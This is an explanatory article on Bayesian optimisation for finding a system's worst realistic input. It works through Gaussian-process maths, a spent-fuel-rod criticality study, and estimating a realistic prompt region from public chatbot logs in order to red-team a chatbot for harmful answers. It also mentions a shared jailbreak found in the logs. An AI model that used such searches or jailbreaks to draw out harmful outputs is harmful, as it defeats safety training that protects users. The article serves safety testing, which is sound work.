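# Searching for the worst realistic prompt: Bayesian optimisation over an input region estimated from usage logs

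## The question being asked and the statistics needed to answer it

Worst-case search over realistic inputs tests a system for its most harmful failure on the inputs it could plausibly receive in use. The tester works out from past inputs what a realistic one looks like, scores the system on a modest number of realistic inputs, and then uses a statistical model of the scores so far to pick each further input. This last step is called Bayesian optimisation and is much older than the full method. *Sequential Design of Mixture Experiments with an Empirically Determined Input Domain* (Bachoc, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) sets out the method for spent nuclear fuel rods. Researchers have also used parts of it to find failures in large language models.

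For a chatbot, the tester wants to know the worst thing the target model (the AI model being tested) does on a prompt that a user might really send. The tester has a log of the prompts users have sent and can pay for a few thousand tests. In each test, the tester sends one prompt to the target model and passes the response to a grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The grader scores the response, with a higher score meaning worse harm. This is a form of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before anyone else does, although much red-teaming sets no limit on how odd the attacking prompt may be.

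### Three questions that are easy to run together

Suppose the chatbot gives advice about medicines, and its makers worry that it might tell a parent to give a child too much of one.

Testers could ask how often the model gives the dangerous advice. The answer is the failure's prevalence, the share of real traffic on which it occurs, and the natural way to estimate it is to draw conversations at random from the log and count the failures. Testers could instead ask whether any input at all will make the model give this advice. They may then type anything, such as a page of random symbols, a cipher, or a role-play in which the model is a careless doctor. A success would show that a determined attacker can obtain the advice, but it would be weak evidence about what an ordinary parent will read.

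A worst-case search instead looks for the prompt, among those a tired parent might plausibly write, that leads to the most dangerous answer, and measures how dangerous that answer is. The model might respond safely every time a parent simply asks for the right dose, but fail when the parent adds that the child threw up the last spoonful and has also had a second syrup with the same ingredient. Such a prompt is not unusual. The input region is the set of inputs that the tester judges realistic, and the worst credible input is the prompt in that region with the highest score.

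The answers can differ widely. If one prompt in 100,000 sets off the overdose, a random sample of 3,000 prompts will contain no such prompt about 97 times in 100, so a tester who only counts failures will usually report none. A search for high scores is more likely to find such a prompt, which would show the tester how bad the response is but not how many parents will receive it. Replaying the whole log would not establish the worst case either, because the worst credible input may be one that nobody has typed yet. Bachoc and colleagues describe a similar choice in nuclear safety, where engineers can identify the worst cases and avert them, or contain the consequences of accidents probabilistically. They write that practical considerations may decide which approach to use.

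### Predicting the score of an untested prompt

Nearly every realistic prompt will go untested, whatever the budget. The tester therefore needs a surrogate, which is a fast statistical model that predicts the score of an untested prompt and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Here f(x) denotes the score of prompt x, and we assume for now that the same prompt always gets the same score. In practice, a chatbot can answer the same prompt in several ways and get different scores, but the theory is much easier to learn without this noise.

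*Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998) traces the usual surrogate partly to geologists of the early 1960s, who had drilled cores at a few places and wanted to estimate the concentration of a mineral everywhere in between. Ordinary regression suits such problems badly because it needs a formula for the shape of the function, which nobody has, and treats the errors around the fitted curve as independent. When the function is deterministic, those errors are parts of the function that the formula leaves out, so if the curve is too low at one point, it is almost certainly too low right next to it. Jones and colleagues therefore concentrate on modelling the correlation between errors and reduce the regression formula to a constant.

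Before testing a prompt, the tester describes its unknown score by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The distribution represents the tester's uncertainty; the score itself is not random, as Jones and colleagues point out. A second, similar prompt has the same μ and σ, and the two scores have correlation ρ. If the first prompt scores y, the predicted score for the second moves from μ to μ + ρ(y − μ), and its variance shrinks from σ² to σ²(1 − ρ²). The test therefore leaves little uncertainty about the second score when ρ is near 1, and gives no information about it when ρ is 0.

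A Gaussian process extends this to any number of prompts. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, with the property that the values of the function at any finite collection of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients fix it: a mean function, often just the constant μ, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the scores of x and x′. A common kernel is the squared exponential:

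k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−d²/ℓ²)

d is the distance between the two inputs, and ℓ is the length-scale, roughly the distance beyond which their scores are only weakly related. When an input has several coordinates, each can have its own length-scale, and a coordinate with a very long one has almost no effect on the modelled score. The squared exponential describes very smooth functions. De Ath, Everson and Fieldsend (2021), in *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?*, report the objection that it is too smooth for real physical processes, and use the rougher Matérn kernel instead. Whichever kernel the tester picks, it builds in the method's central assumption that closeness between inputs is informative about their scores.

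After n tests the tester has a list of scores, y. Let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values between the tested inputs, and let k(x) be the list of n kernel values between them and a new input x. The rule for conditioning a joint normal distribution then gives the posterior mean m(x) and posterior variance s²(x), that is, the prediction and its uncertainty in the light of the tests:

m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ)

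s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The differences y − μ are the amounts by which the tested scores departed from the prior mean. The list k(x) gives more weight to differences at prompts close to x. The inverse table K⁻¹ corrects for overlap, so that two tested prompts that are nearly identical count for little more than one. In the variance formula, the part after the minus sign is the uncertainty that the tests have removed. The scores do not appear in this formula, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends only on which prompts were tested.

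A small example may help. Lay the prompts out along a line, with similar ones close together, and let scores run from 0 to 10. The tester's prior mean is 3 and the prior standard deviation is 2, with a length-scale of 1. Prompt A, at position 0, has scored 2, and prompt B, at position 2, has scored 6. What about an untested prompt C at position 1.2? The kernel puts its correlation with A at 0.237 and with B at 0.527, while A and B are almost unrelated at 0.018. Working through the formula, A's surprise of −1 gets a weight of 0.227 and B's surprise of +3 gets a weight of 0.523:

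m = 3 + 0.227 × (−1) + 0.523 × 3 = 4.34

s² = 4 × (1 − 0.237 × 0.227 − 0.527 × 0.523) = 2.68, so s = 1.64

So C probably scores higher than an average prompt and lower than B, but this is still quite uncertain. The formulas return the known scores with zero uncertainty at A and B, and they return the prior (3, give or take 2) far from both.

The example took μ, σ and ℓ as given, but the tester has to estimate them from the scores, usually by choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable. The surrogate's predictions are then somewhat overconfident because they don't account for the uncertainty in these estimates. De Ath and colleagues tested the more careful alternative of averaging over many plausible values, using 15 standard test problems with 2 to 10 variables and four levels of noise. Without noise, the best-performing method combined this averaging with separate length-scales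 and the selection rule described next. The choice of method mattered much less with more noise.

Jones and colleagues also insist on checking the surrogate before using it to guide the search. They leave out one tested point at a time, predict it from the others, and see whether the true value falls within three standard errors of the prediction. On one test function, with 21 points, one residual was about 4 standard errors and the predictions were systematically biased. Modelling the logarithm of the function brought all the residuals within three standard errors. The predictions were still not very accurate, but the surrogate's standard errors now reflected that inaccuracy reasonably well, as the search requires.

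### Choosing the next test

Repeatedly testing wherever the surrogate predicts the highest score, and updating it after each test, tends to get stuck at a local optimum. Jones and colleagues show the same problem when minimising a function of one variable sampled at five points. The predicted minimum was almost exactly at a local minimum, so further tests there would only have measured the wrong spot more precisely. Testing wherever uncertainty is greatest is no better, since it ignores whether the score is likely to be high.

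The tester needs an acquisition function, a rule that ranks untested inputs by how useful it would be to test them. The most widely used is expected improvement. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, motivates it with a thought experiment in which the tester has one test left and must then report the highest-scoring input tested, which for a tester of chatbots is the most harmful one. Let b be the highest score so far. Testing an input x raises the highest score by f(x) − b if its score f(x) is above b, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The tester does not know f(x), but can calculate the average gain from the surrogate's normal distribution for f(x), which has mean m and standard deviation s.

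Write f(x) = m + s·u, where u is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Set z = (m − b)/s. The improvement is positive exactly when u is greater than −z, so the expected improvement is

EI(x) = ∫ (m − b + s·u) φ(u) du, for u running from −z to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral splits in two. The constant m − b comes out multiplied by the probability that u exceeds −z, which by the symmetry of the bell curve equals Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. What remains is s times the integral of u·φ(u). Since the derivative of φ(u) is −u·φ(u), that integral equals φ(−z), which is the same as φ(z). Hence

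EI(x) = (m − b) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (m − b)/s.

*Bayesian Optimisation* (2025), a paper on searches with constraints, gives the formula in this form. Jones and colleagues minimise, so b and m are swapped in their version. At an input already tested, s and the expected improvement are both zero.

Φ(z) is the probability that x beats the record. The term (m − b)Φ(z) favours inputs with a high predicted score and is negative when the prediction is below b. The term s φ(z) is positive wherever there is any uncertainty, so a highly uncertain input can still be chosen even when its predicted score is poor. The formula's partial derivatives are Φ(z) with respect to m and φ(z) with respect to s. Both are positive, so the formula's value increases with both the predicted score and the uncertainty.

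In the example with A and B the record is 6. Here is prompt C beside three other untested candidates:

| Position of candidate | Predicted score m | Uncertainty s | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (prompt C) | 4.34 | 1.64 | 0.13 |
| 2.2 (very close to B) | 5.89 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 2.6 (a little beyond B) | 5.11 | 1.43 | 0.23 |
| 6.0 (far from both) | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

The candidate next to B has the highest predicted score, but it is so similar to B that its score is unlikely to differ much. The distant candidate has the most uncertain score, but it would have to score far above its prediction to beat B. Expected improvement is highest for the prompt at 2.6, which is near enough to B to look promising and far enough away to be worth testing.

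The rule is exactly right only in Frazier's situation, where one test is left; a tester with a thousand left might do better to spend some of them purely on learning. The optimal plan for many tests can be written down but is extremely hard to compute, and Frazier judges that the available approximations often take more effort than they are worth. De Ath and colleagues note that expected improvement often stays too close to the best input found so far and can settle on a local peak. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2022) make much the same criticism in their survey, *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization*. Alternatives include the upper confidence bound, which ranks inputs by m plus some multiple of s. Even so, *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of automated experiments on materials, still describes expected improvement as the standard starting point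 and a Gaussian process as the most common surrogate.

### The loop

Put together, the surrogate and the acquisition function make a short procedure, which Jones and colleagues named efficient global optimisation:

1. Choose an initial set of inputs spread evenly over the region, and test them. Jones and colleagues use about ten per variable.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all scores so far, and check it.
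3. Find the input with the highest expected improvement. This is a search in its own right, but a cheap one, since it consults only the surrogate.
4. Test that input and add its score to the data.
5. Go back to fitting, and stop when the budget runs out or when the highest expected improvement has become negligible. Report the highest-scoring input found.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes current engineering uses of the same cycle of selecting, evaluating and updating.

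In the five-point example, the loop moved on from a local optimum to the unexplored stretch on its right, which plain prediction could not do. Expected improvement peaked in both places but was higher at the local optimum, so the first new test went there. That test removed most of the expected improvement at the local optimum, so the next one went to the unexplored stretch.

Jones and colleagues ran the procedure on four standard test functions, stopping when the expected improvement fell below 1% of the best value so far. It stopped after 28, 32 and 34 evaluations on the three functions with two or three variables, and after 84 on the one with six. The true errors at that point were 0.2%, 0.1%, 1.7% and 1.9% respectively. These are very few evaluations, but the rule stopped too soon on two of the four functions, and the six-variable function needed 121 evaluations to come within 1% of the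 true optimum. Jones and colleagues explain that the surrogate is a little overconfident, as described above, and that the rule counts only the gain from one more evaluation, even when the tester could still run many. Requiring the criterion to hold twice in a row reduced the two larger errors to 0.5% and 0.6%. Stopping early is a problem for someone looking for a harmful response, because the rule tends to indicate that the search is finished when more evaluations are needed.

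### Origins, and the problems it suits

Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, went back to the Soviet literature and corrects parts of the usual history of the method. That history starts with Harold Kushner, whose papers of 1962 and 1964 already had a Gaussian process surrogate and proposed two acquisition functions: an upper confidence bound and the probability of beating a target. Expected improvement first appeared in 1971, in a paper by Šaltenis, who tested it on a Soviet mainframe with functions of up to 32 variables. The usual history credits it to Jonas Mockus, as do Wang and colleagues, who give the date 1975. Mockus's first paper on the subject came a year after Šaltenis's and cites it, but he was mainly interested in a related quantity, the expected rise in the maximum of the surrogate's prediction. Schonlau and Jones reintroduced expected improvement in the late 1990s for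 computationally demanding simulations, and the usual history credits them and Welch with bringing the method to engineers in 1998. By 2001 Jones preferred the probability of improvement, computed for a whole range of targets, because he worried about how expected improvement behaves when the surrogate is wrong. The field's present popularity dates from 2012, when Snoek and colleagues used the method to tune neural networks and beat careful tuning by hand.

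Frazier advises using Bayesian optimisation when the function is continuous, has no more than about 20 variables, and takes so much time or money to evaluate that the budget is typically a few hundred evaluations. The set of permitted inputs should also be simple, typically a box, so that one can easily tell whether an input belongs to it.

The limit on variables is a rule of thumb with good reasons behind it. Wang and colleagues explain that the search space grows exponentially with the number of variables, far faster than the number of tests anyone can run, so a distance-based kernel has less and less information to work with. The number of parameters to estimate usually grows too. Expected improvement becomes nearly flat over large areas, which makes its peak hard to find, and different candidates can end up with almost the same estimated uncertainty, which then no longer helps to choose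 between them. The number of variables that affect the output perhaps matters more than the total. Jones and colleagues describe an integrated circuit with 36 inputs, most of which the engineers had expected to be unimportant. There, 120 initial runs gave good predictions, though Jones and colleagues' own rule requires three times as many. The time needed to fit a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests makes the fit take about eight times as long.

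The chatbot problem meets this advice only in part. As the method assumes, each test uses resources and the target model is a black box, and a few thousand tests is more than the method usually needs. But the method searches over points in a box, and a prompt is a string of words. To measure distance between prompts, the tester first has to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers, commonly hundreds long, arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The boundary of the input region is also unknown. Most points in the embedding space correspond to nothing a user would write, and the log is the only evidence of which ones do.

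## The complete method on spent nuclear fuel rods

Bachoc and colleagues applied the whole method to a real problem, the storage of used reactor fuel. They estimated an input region from a log in two ways and searched each region for the highest score. They also knew the score of every input in the log, which testers rarely do, so we can compare the search with simply rerunning the logged inputs.

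### Why the shape of a burn-up curve matters

Used fuel can still sustain a chain reaction if it is stored badly. The criticality coefficient, or k-effective, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation of the reaction. The reaction dies out if k-effective is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so k-effective must stay below 1 in stored fuel.

Fuel becomes less reactive as it is used, so it is wasteful for engineers to treat all stored fuel as if it were fresh. Burn-up is the energy that fuel has produced per unit of mass, and burn-up credit means accounting for the resulting loss of reactivity. Rods found to be more stable can then go to a facility with looser storage requirements.

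Fuel burns unevenly along its length. Wagner, DeHart and Parks explain in *Recommendations for Addressing Axial Burnup in PWR Burnup Credit Analyses* that neutrons leak out near the ends of a fuel assembly (a bundle of rods), so the ends burn less. In a typical assembly from a pressurised-water reactor, burn-up is about 1.1 times the average in the middle and about half the average at the ends. The under-burnt fuel towards the ends largely determines how reactive the assembly is, so an engineer who assumes the average burn-up along the whole length will underestimate k for well-used fuel. The *Summary Report on the French Burnup Credit Working Group* (2017), from France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, warns against this assumption above 30 gigawatt-days per tonne. Wagner and colleagues found that it starts to underestimate k at a lower burn-up, generally between 15 and 25, depending on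 the fuel, how long it has cooled and which materials the calculation includes.

So engineers have to assume an uneven, pessimistic shape and decide how pessimistic to make it. A French method from the early 1980s allowed no more burn-up than the average over the 50 least-burnt centimetres. The working group, set up in 1997, wanted something less severe. It found that a deliberately distorted shape could overstate k by up to 0.11, a very large amount when the limit is 1. Wagner and colleagues tried something similar, lowering the burn-up in each zone of an already bad curve to the minimum in that zone. This raised k by as much as 0.05 and was, in their words, "a significant departure from reality".

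Engineers could also simulate the curves in the log and keep the worst, as Wagner and colleagues did with 2,988 recorded curves. But Bachoc and colleagues wanted a "worst-but-credible" case, which might not be in the log.

Richet, Caplin and colleagues (2013), in *Using the Efficient Global Optimization Algorithm to Assist Nuclear Criticality Safety Assessment*, had already used efficient global optimisation to search for the worst combination of simulator inputs over an operating range. Yann Richet is also an author of the later paper, which adds a way to estimate an unknown region from past inputs.

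### The log and the simulator

Each input is a curve giving the burn-up at 18 equally spaced heights. Bachoc and colleagues divide each curve by its average, so the 18 values average 1. The curve then describes only how burn-up is distributed along the rod, not how much there is in total.

The log is a public database of fuel from pressurised-water reactors. According to OECD NEA's *ZZ PWR-AXBUPRO-SNL, Computed Axial Burnup Profile Database for PWR* (2002), it holds 3,169 curves from 106 operating cycles, all calculated with reactor codes rather than measured. The curves describe about 1,700 assemblies from 20 reactors, roughly 4% of the assemblies discharged by 1994, and many assemblies appear at more than one stage of use. Bachoc and colleagues used 3,158 of the curves.

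There is some reason to think a log can define a region here. IRSN reports that 3,000 curves measured at the La Hague reprocessing plant differed little after normalisation for fuel of similar total burn-up. But the database is not a random sample. Wagner and colleagues found that one contributor knew what the database was for and deliberately sent in the curves with the steepest ends. For a safety study this errs on the side of caution, but it makes steep curves look more common than they are.

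They also traced the four most reactive curves in the highest burn-up range to a single reactor that had been switching fuel designs. The new assemblies had suppressed burning at the ends of the old ones beside them. A log compiled before the changeover would have contained none of these curves.

To score a curve, Bachoc and colleagues ran CRISTAL, a simulation package that calculates the state of the fuel in each of the 18 zones and then estimates k by following randomly simulated neutrons, so two runs on the same curve give slightly different scores. A run takes about 15 minutes, so all 3,158 curves need about 790 hours of computing, which was feasible for the team. The 50 safest curves scored between 0.86149 and 0.86665, and the 50 most dangerous between 0.92758 and 0.94123. The safest rods had burned evenly and the most dangerous ones unevenly, as the physics predicts.

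### The first region: limits taken from the logged curves

Bachoc and colleagues describe the logged curves as a skeleton of the full set of inputs that a tester should consider. Their first way of filling in the rest is to look at the curves, pick out features that they share, and allow any new curve that stays within the same limits. A small tolerance on each limit admits curves slightly more extreme than any on record. They used four families of constraint:

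1. **Bounds.** The burn-up at each end of the rod must lie between the lowest and highest values in the log at that height, widened by 0.05 in both directions.
2. **Increments.** For the two steps nearest each end, the change from one height to the next must lie within the range of changes in the log, widened by 0.03 in both directions.
3. **Maximum variation.** Between the third and seventeenth heights, the largest single step, up or down, may exceed the largest in the log by at most 0.03.
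4. **Total variation.** Over the same stretch, the sizes of all the steps added together may exceed the largest such total in the log by at most 0.1.

Most logged curves rise steeply at one end, stay fairly level and then fall steeply at the other. The bounds and increments preserve this pattern, and the two variation limits keep the middle from becoming too jagged. All 3,158 logged curves satisfy the constraints automatically. Choosing the constraints took only basic physics and a look at the plots, so a statistician can do it, which Bachoc and colleagues count as an advantage. They add that the constraints could benefit from confirmation by nuclear scientists, especially when fewer curves have been logged.

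The resulting region is broad because each limit applies to one feature at a time. A curve can combine the least-burnt bottom end in the log with the least-burnt top end, even if no rod had both. The region also has no gaps, because the average of any two curves that satisfy the constraints satisfies them too. The average lies between the two curves and varies no more than the more variable one.

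### The second region: a density over curve shapes

The other estimate measures how densely the logged curves cluster around a proposed one. Eighteen heights per curve are rather many for this, so Bachoc and colleagues first approximate each curve as a weighted sum of eight fixed, smooth functions called splines, which reduces it to a list of eight weights, α = (α₁, …, α₈). Even the worst-fitting of the 3,158 curves is close to its approximation.

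They then place a small bell-shaped bump around each logged curve in the eight-dimensional space of weights and average the bumps. This is a kernel density estimate:

ρ(α) = (1/n) Σᵢ Πₖ (1/λₖ) φ((αₖ − αₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)/λₖ)

Here n is the number of logged curves, αₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the k-th weight of logged curve i, and φ is the normal density, as before. The "kernel" is the shape of the bump, not a Gaussian process kernel. The density ρ is high where many logged curves have similar weights.

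The bandwidth λₖ sets the width of the bumps in the k-th weight. Bumps that are too narrow give every new curve a density near zero, and bumps that are too wide spread density over shapes unlike anything in the log. Bachoc and colleagues choose the bandwidths by cross-validation. They leave out each logged curve in turn, compute the density at that curve from all the others, and pick the bandwidths that maximise the sum of the logarithms of these densities. The eight resulting bandwidths are between 0.015 and 0.021.

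The last step is to decide how much density makes a curve realistic. Bachoc and colleagues fix a distance Δ = 0.05 and look for a threshold T low enough to admit every curve within Δ of a logged one. The distance between two curves is the square root of their average squared difference along the rod. The hardest case is a logged curve with no neighbours, where only its own bump contributes to the density. They therefore take T to be the lowest value that a single bump reaches within Δ of its centre:

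T = min (1/n) Πₖ (1/λₖ) φ(αₖ/λₖ), over all α whose curve is within Δ of zero.

Neighbouring curves can only add to the density, so the same threshold should work for them. A larger distance Δ lowers T and enlarges the region. The reported value of T is 54.86. One formula in the paper gives Δ as the minimum density for the search, but it is clear from the text that this should be T.

A density of 54.86 is hard to interpret by itself, because densities in eight dimensions can be enormous. With the published bandwidths, the density at a completely isolated logged curve is about 19 million. It falls to 54.86 about five bandwidths away, if we divide the difference in each weight by that weight's bandwidth.

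This explains why the midpoint between two logged curves can fall outside the region. If two isolated curves are twelve bandwidths apart, their midpoint is six bandwidths from each, and each bump contributes only about 0.3 there. The total of 0.6 is roughly a hundredth of the threshold, so the midpoint is excluded although both curves are admitted. Bachoc and colleagues plot a real example in which one curve is isolated, the other has closer neighbours, and the density drops below the threshold between them.

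Excluding the midpoint is sensible if the two curves come from different ways of running a reactor and no rods ever fall between them, but it is a mistake if such rods exist and the log is too small to include one. The density estimate cannot distinguish these cases. The constraints always allow the midpoint, which is one reason to expect the two regions to differ.

The published numbers also seem slightly inconsistent with the rule. Adding 0.05 to all eight weights moves a curve by no more than 0.05 at any height, so the rule should admit the new curve. But the new curve is about eight bandwidths from the old one, well past the point where an isolated bump falls to 54.86. If 54.86 was the threshold in the actual search, the region around isolated curves was narrower than the rule was meant to allow.

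### What the search found

For each region, Bachoc and colleagues grouped the logged curves into 100 clusters and started from the curve nearest the centre of each, so that the starting curves were spread widely over the log. They fitted a Gaussian process to the 100 scores and ran 100 steps of expected improvement, adjusted for the simulator's noise. They limited the search to 200 runs per region because they expect future versions of the simulation to be slower. Two hundred runs take about 50 hours, compared with 790 hours for the whole log.

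| Source of the worst curve | Highest k | Excess over the log |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,158 logged curves | 0.94123 | – |
| Search within the constraints | 0.95535 | 0.01412 |
| Search within the density region | 0.94761 | 0.00638 |

Both searches found curves more dangerous than any in the log. Simulator noise probably doesn't explain this, since Bachoc and colleagues imitate it elsewhere with a standard deviation of 0.0005, far smaller than either increase over the worst logged value. All three values are still below 1. The worst logged value is below 1 by about 0.059, and the constrained search reduces that margin by 24% and the density search by 11%.

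The two excesses differ by a factor of about 2.2. Both regions were built from the same 3,158 curves, and the simulator and number of runs were also the same, so the difference comes only from the choice of region, including how each region represents a curve. Neither choice was careless, but a tester who reported only one of the two maxima would be giving a figure that depended heavily on a decision made before the search.

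A longer search might close some of the gap. The constrained search converged fairly quickly, but Bachoc and colleagues think more steps would probably have raised the density result. They suggest the tolerances and Δ may explain the difference, and point out that the constraints allow a wider range of curves because they do not reduce each curve to eight weights. The constrained search has 17 free dimensions, because requiring the 18 values to average 1 removes one.

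A region can produce a higher score either by including dangerous rods that the other one misses or by including rods that no reactor would produce, so the higher score under the constraints is not enough reason to prefer them. The worst curve under the constraints is more jagged than the one from the density region, and both differ from the worst logged curve by an amount that Bachoc and colleagues call "moderate but non-negligible". The most helpful evidence would be a reactor engineer's judgement on whether any plausible operating history leads to these curves, but the paper does not report one.

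The shape of the curves also changes as fuel is used, and a curve from lightly used fuel generally overstates k when applied to heavily used fuel. Wagner and colleagues therefore sorted their curves into twelve ranges of total burn-up, but Bachoc and colleagues pool all the curves in one region, so their worst case may combine a realistic shape with a total burn-up at which that shape does not occur.

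The results also bear on an argument for only replaying the log. Wagner and colleagues considered it very unlikely that notably worse curves exist, because in eleven of the twelve ranges the worst logged curve scored more than three standard deviations above the mean. This isn't very reassuring, because in two of the ranges the worst curve was more than ten standard deviations above the mean. That suggests a long tail of high scores, in which the next extreme case may be worse still. Their other argument is stronger. The safety calculation applies the worst curve to all 32 assemblies in a container, and replacing one of them with a far worse assembly would add less than about 0.005 to k. The searches by Bachoc and colleagues do not contradict this, since they show that more dangerous curves fit the estimated regions but not how often rods with such curves occur.

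### Tests where the answer is known

Nobody knows the true worst credible fuel rod, so the main experiment cannot show how close the search came to it. Bachoc and colleagues therefore also ran the method on two artificial problems with known maxima. Both use a score of the form

y(x) = −r − sin²(3r),

where r is the distance between the curve x and a chosen target curve. The score is 0 at the target and negative everywhere else. The sine term adds ripples, so a search can get stuck on a ring of fairly good curves some way from the target.

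In the first problem, the target is one of the logged fuel curves (or its spline version, for the density region), and the scores have a little random noise. The second problem uses an unrelated family of curves, each with 21 heights and generated from three parameters. The log is 1,000 random members of this family, and the target lies slightly outside it. The best score within the family is about −0.08, according to a brute-force calculation with a million evaluations. Bachoc and colleagues kept the splines, tolerances and Δ from the fuel-rod study to see whether they would work on a different problem.

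| Problem | Region | Starting points + search steps | Best at start | Best after search | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel curves | Constraints | 100 + 50 | −0.75 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Fuel curves | Density | 100 + 50 | −0.71 | −0.11 | 0 |
| New family | Constraints | 30 + 30 | −0.89 | −0.48 | −0.08 |
| New family | Density | 30 + 30 | −0.84 | −0.20 | −0.08 |

In the first problem, the search improved greatly on its starting points. The target was a logged curve, which both regions contain by design, so the result is evidence about the search but not about the estimated regions.

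The second problem is harder and more informative. With the density region, the search closed about 84% of the gap between the best starting point and the true maximum in 60 evaluations. With the constraints, it closed about half and stopped at −0.48. Bachoc and colleagues describe both results as successful and the constrained search as slightly slower, which seems generous to the constrained search. A tester who did not know the true maximum would have seen a large improvement, from −0.89 to −0.48, and could not have known that much better curves remained. In a safety test, that tester would report a worst case that was too mild.

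The constraints gave the higher score on fuel rods, but the density region gave the higher score here, so these experiments don't support a general preference for either.

Neither problem tests the region estimates separately. The true family in the second problem has only three parameters, while both estimated regions let curves vary in many more ways. A search could therefore return a high-scoring curve that does not belong to the family. Bachoc and colleagues compare the curves they found with the true best curve by eye, and the one from the density region looks very close. They do not measure how much of either region lies outside the family.

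### What the authors leave open

In an earlier abstract, Bachoc and colleagues say that their approach is more robust than "the empirical treatment used in industrial practice of today". In the paper they are more cautious, and say that the method still has to be compared with current practice, such as checking fuel against predefined curves. They expect the method to be most useful where such curves are hard to define, as with mixed-oxide fuels.

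They give no general rule for choosing the tolerances or Δ, and say that other applications may need different constraints. They also expect the search to be harder when the inputs are surfaces instead of curves, for example when burn-up varies over time as well as height. If past inputs were recorded at different and widely spaced points, the result could also depend on how a tester fills in the missing values.

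Two larger problems remain. One is finding which features of an input drive the score when the region is only an estimate. The other arises in fields such as climate science, where a model may fail to run on some inputs and nobody knows in advance which ones. The tester would then have to learn the region's boundary during the experiment, by seeing which runs succeed and which fail, instead of estimating it once from a log.

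## Estimating the region of realistic prompts from logs

Bachoc and colleagues could plot all their curves and write down a few limits based on what the curves had in common. Nobody can do that with a chatbot's log, which may hold millions of prompts of any length in dozens of languages. The tester has to decide which log to use, what to delete from it, what counts as one input, how to turn an input into numbers, what rule to use for membership of the region, and how strict to make it. Each of these decisions moves the region's boundary, and moving the boundary made a large difference to the result on the fuel rods.

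### Which log to use

The best log is usually the recent traffic of the system under test, but only the company that runs the system has it. Outsiders can use two large public collections. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from people who were given free access on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, if they agreed to have their conversations published. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from the researchers' own website, where visitors try out and compare models.

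| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Distinct internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Period | April 2023 – May 2024 | April – August 2023 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25, about half the conversations with Vicuna-13B |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average length of a user's message, in tokens (word pieces) | 296 | 70 |
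| Share of exchanges in English | 53% | 78% |

Neither group of users is typical. Zheng and colleagues write that most LMSYS-Chat-1M users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and that scripts had probably submitted some clusters of near-identical prompts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. WildChat's host attracts people who work in IT, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that its anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. At least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.5% of WildChat users' messages. The two collections also differ in subject. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both, identifies a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts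 in WildChat and one of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Questions about homes and cars were less common in WildChat than in Copilot (1.2% against 4.9%), as were those about travel (0.6% against 3.2%). Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

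This skew would badly bias an estimate of prevalence, but it matters less for estimating a region. Even 0.6% of a million conversations is 6,000, which is probably enough to recognise a travel question as realistic. The more serious problem is that the collection misses prompts that only people who have never heard of Hugging Face would write.

Repeated prompts also distort the density estimate. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of WildChat-4.8M consists of conversations whose first 500 characters recur in at least 100 conversations. One such template, a request for image-generator prompts, appears 145,547 times. The estimate adds density around every copy, so prompts close to this template would look extremely realistic. Heavy users have a similar effect. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) found that story-writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat,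 but explanation was the most common after limiting the sample to one conversation per internet address and removing repeated openings. It therefore seems wise to keep only one copy of each template and a few conversations per user when fitting the region.

The tester must also decide whether the region should include prompts from people who misuse the system. In WildChat, 211 users sent 3,903 copies of one widely shared jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. A tester who wants the worst case over all users should keep the copies, since real users sent them. A tester interested in ordinary users can remove them, but the available labels are crude. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dropped WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and the last group included inputs too ambiguous to categorise. That was reasonable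 for the paper's purpose, but in a worst-case search it could remove prompts the tester wants to find, such as a muddled message from a tired parent.

### What to remove for privacy

Logs contain a lot of personal information. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Deleting all such messages would remove about a third of these logs, and probably a larger share of the messages about health, family and money, where a bad answer can do the most damage.

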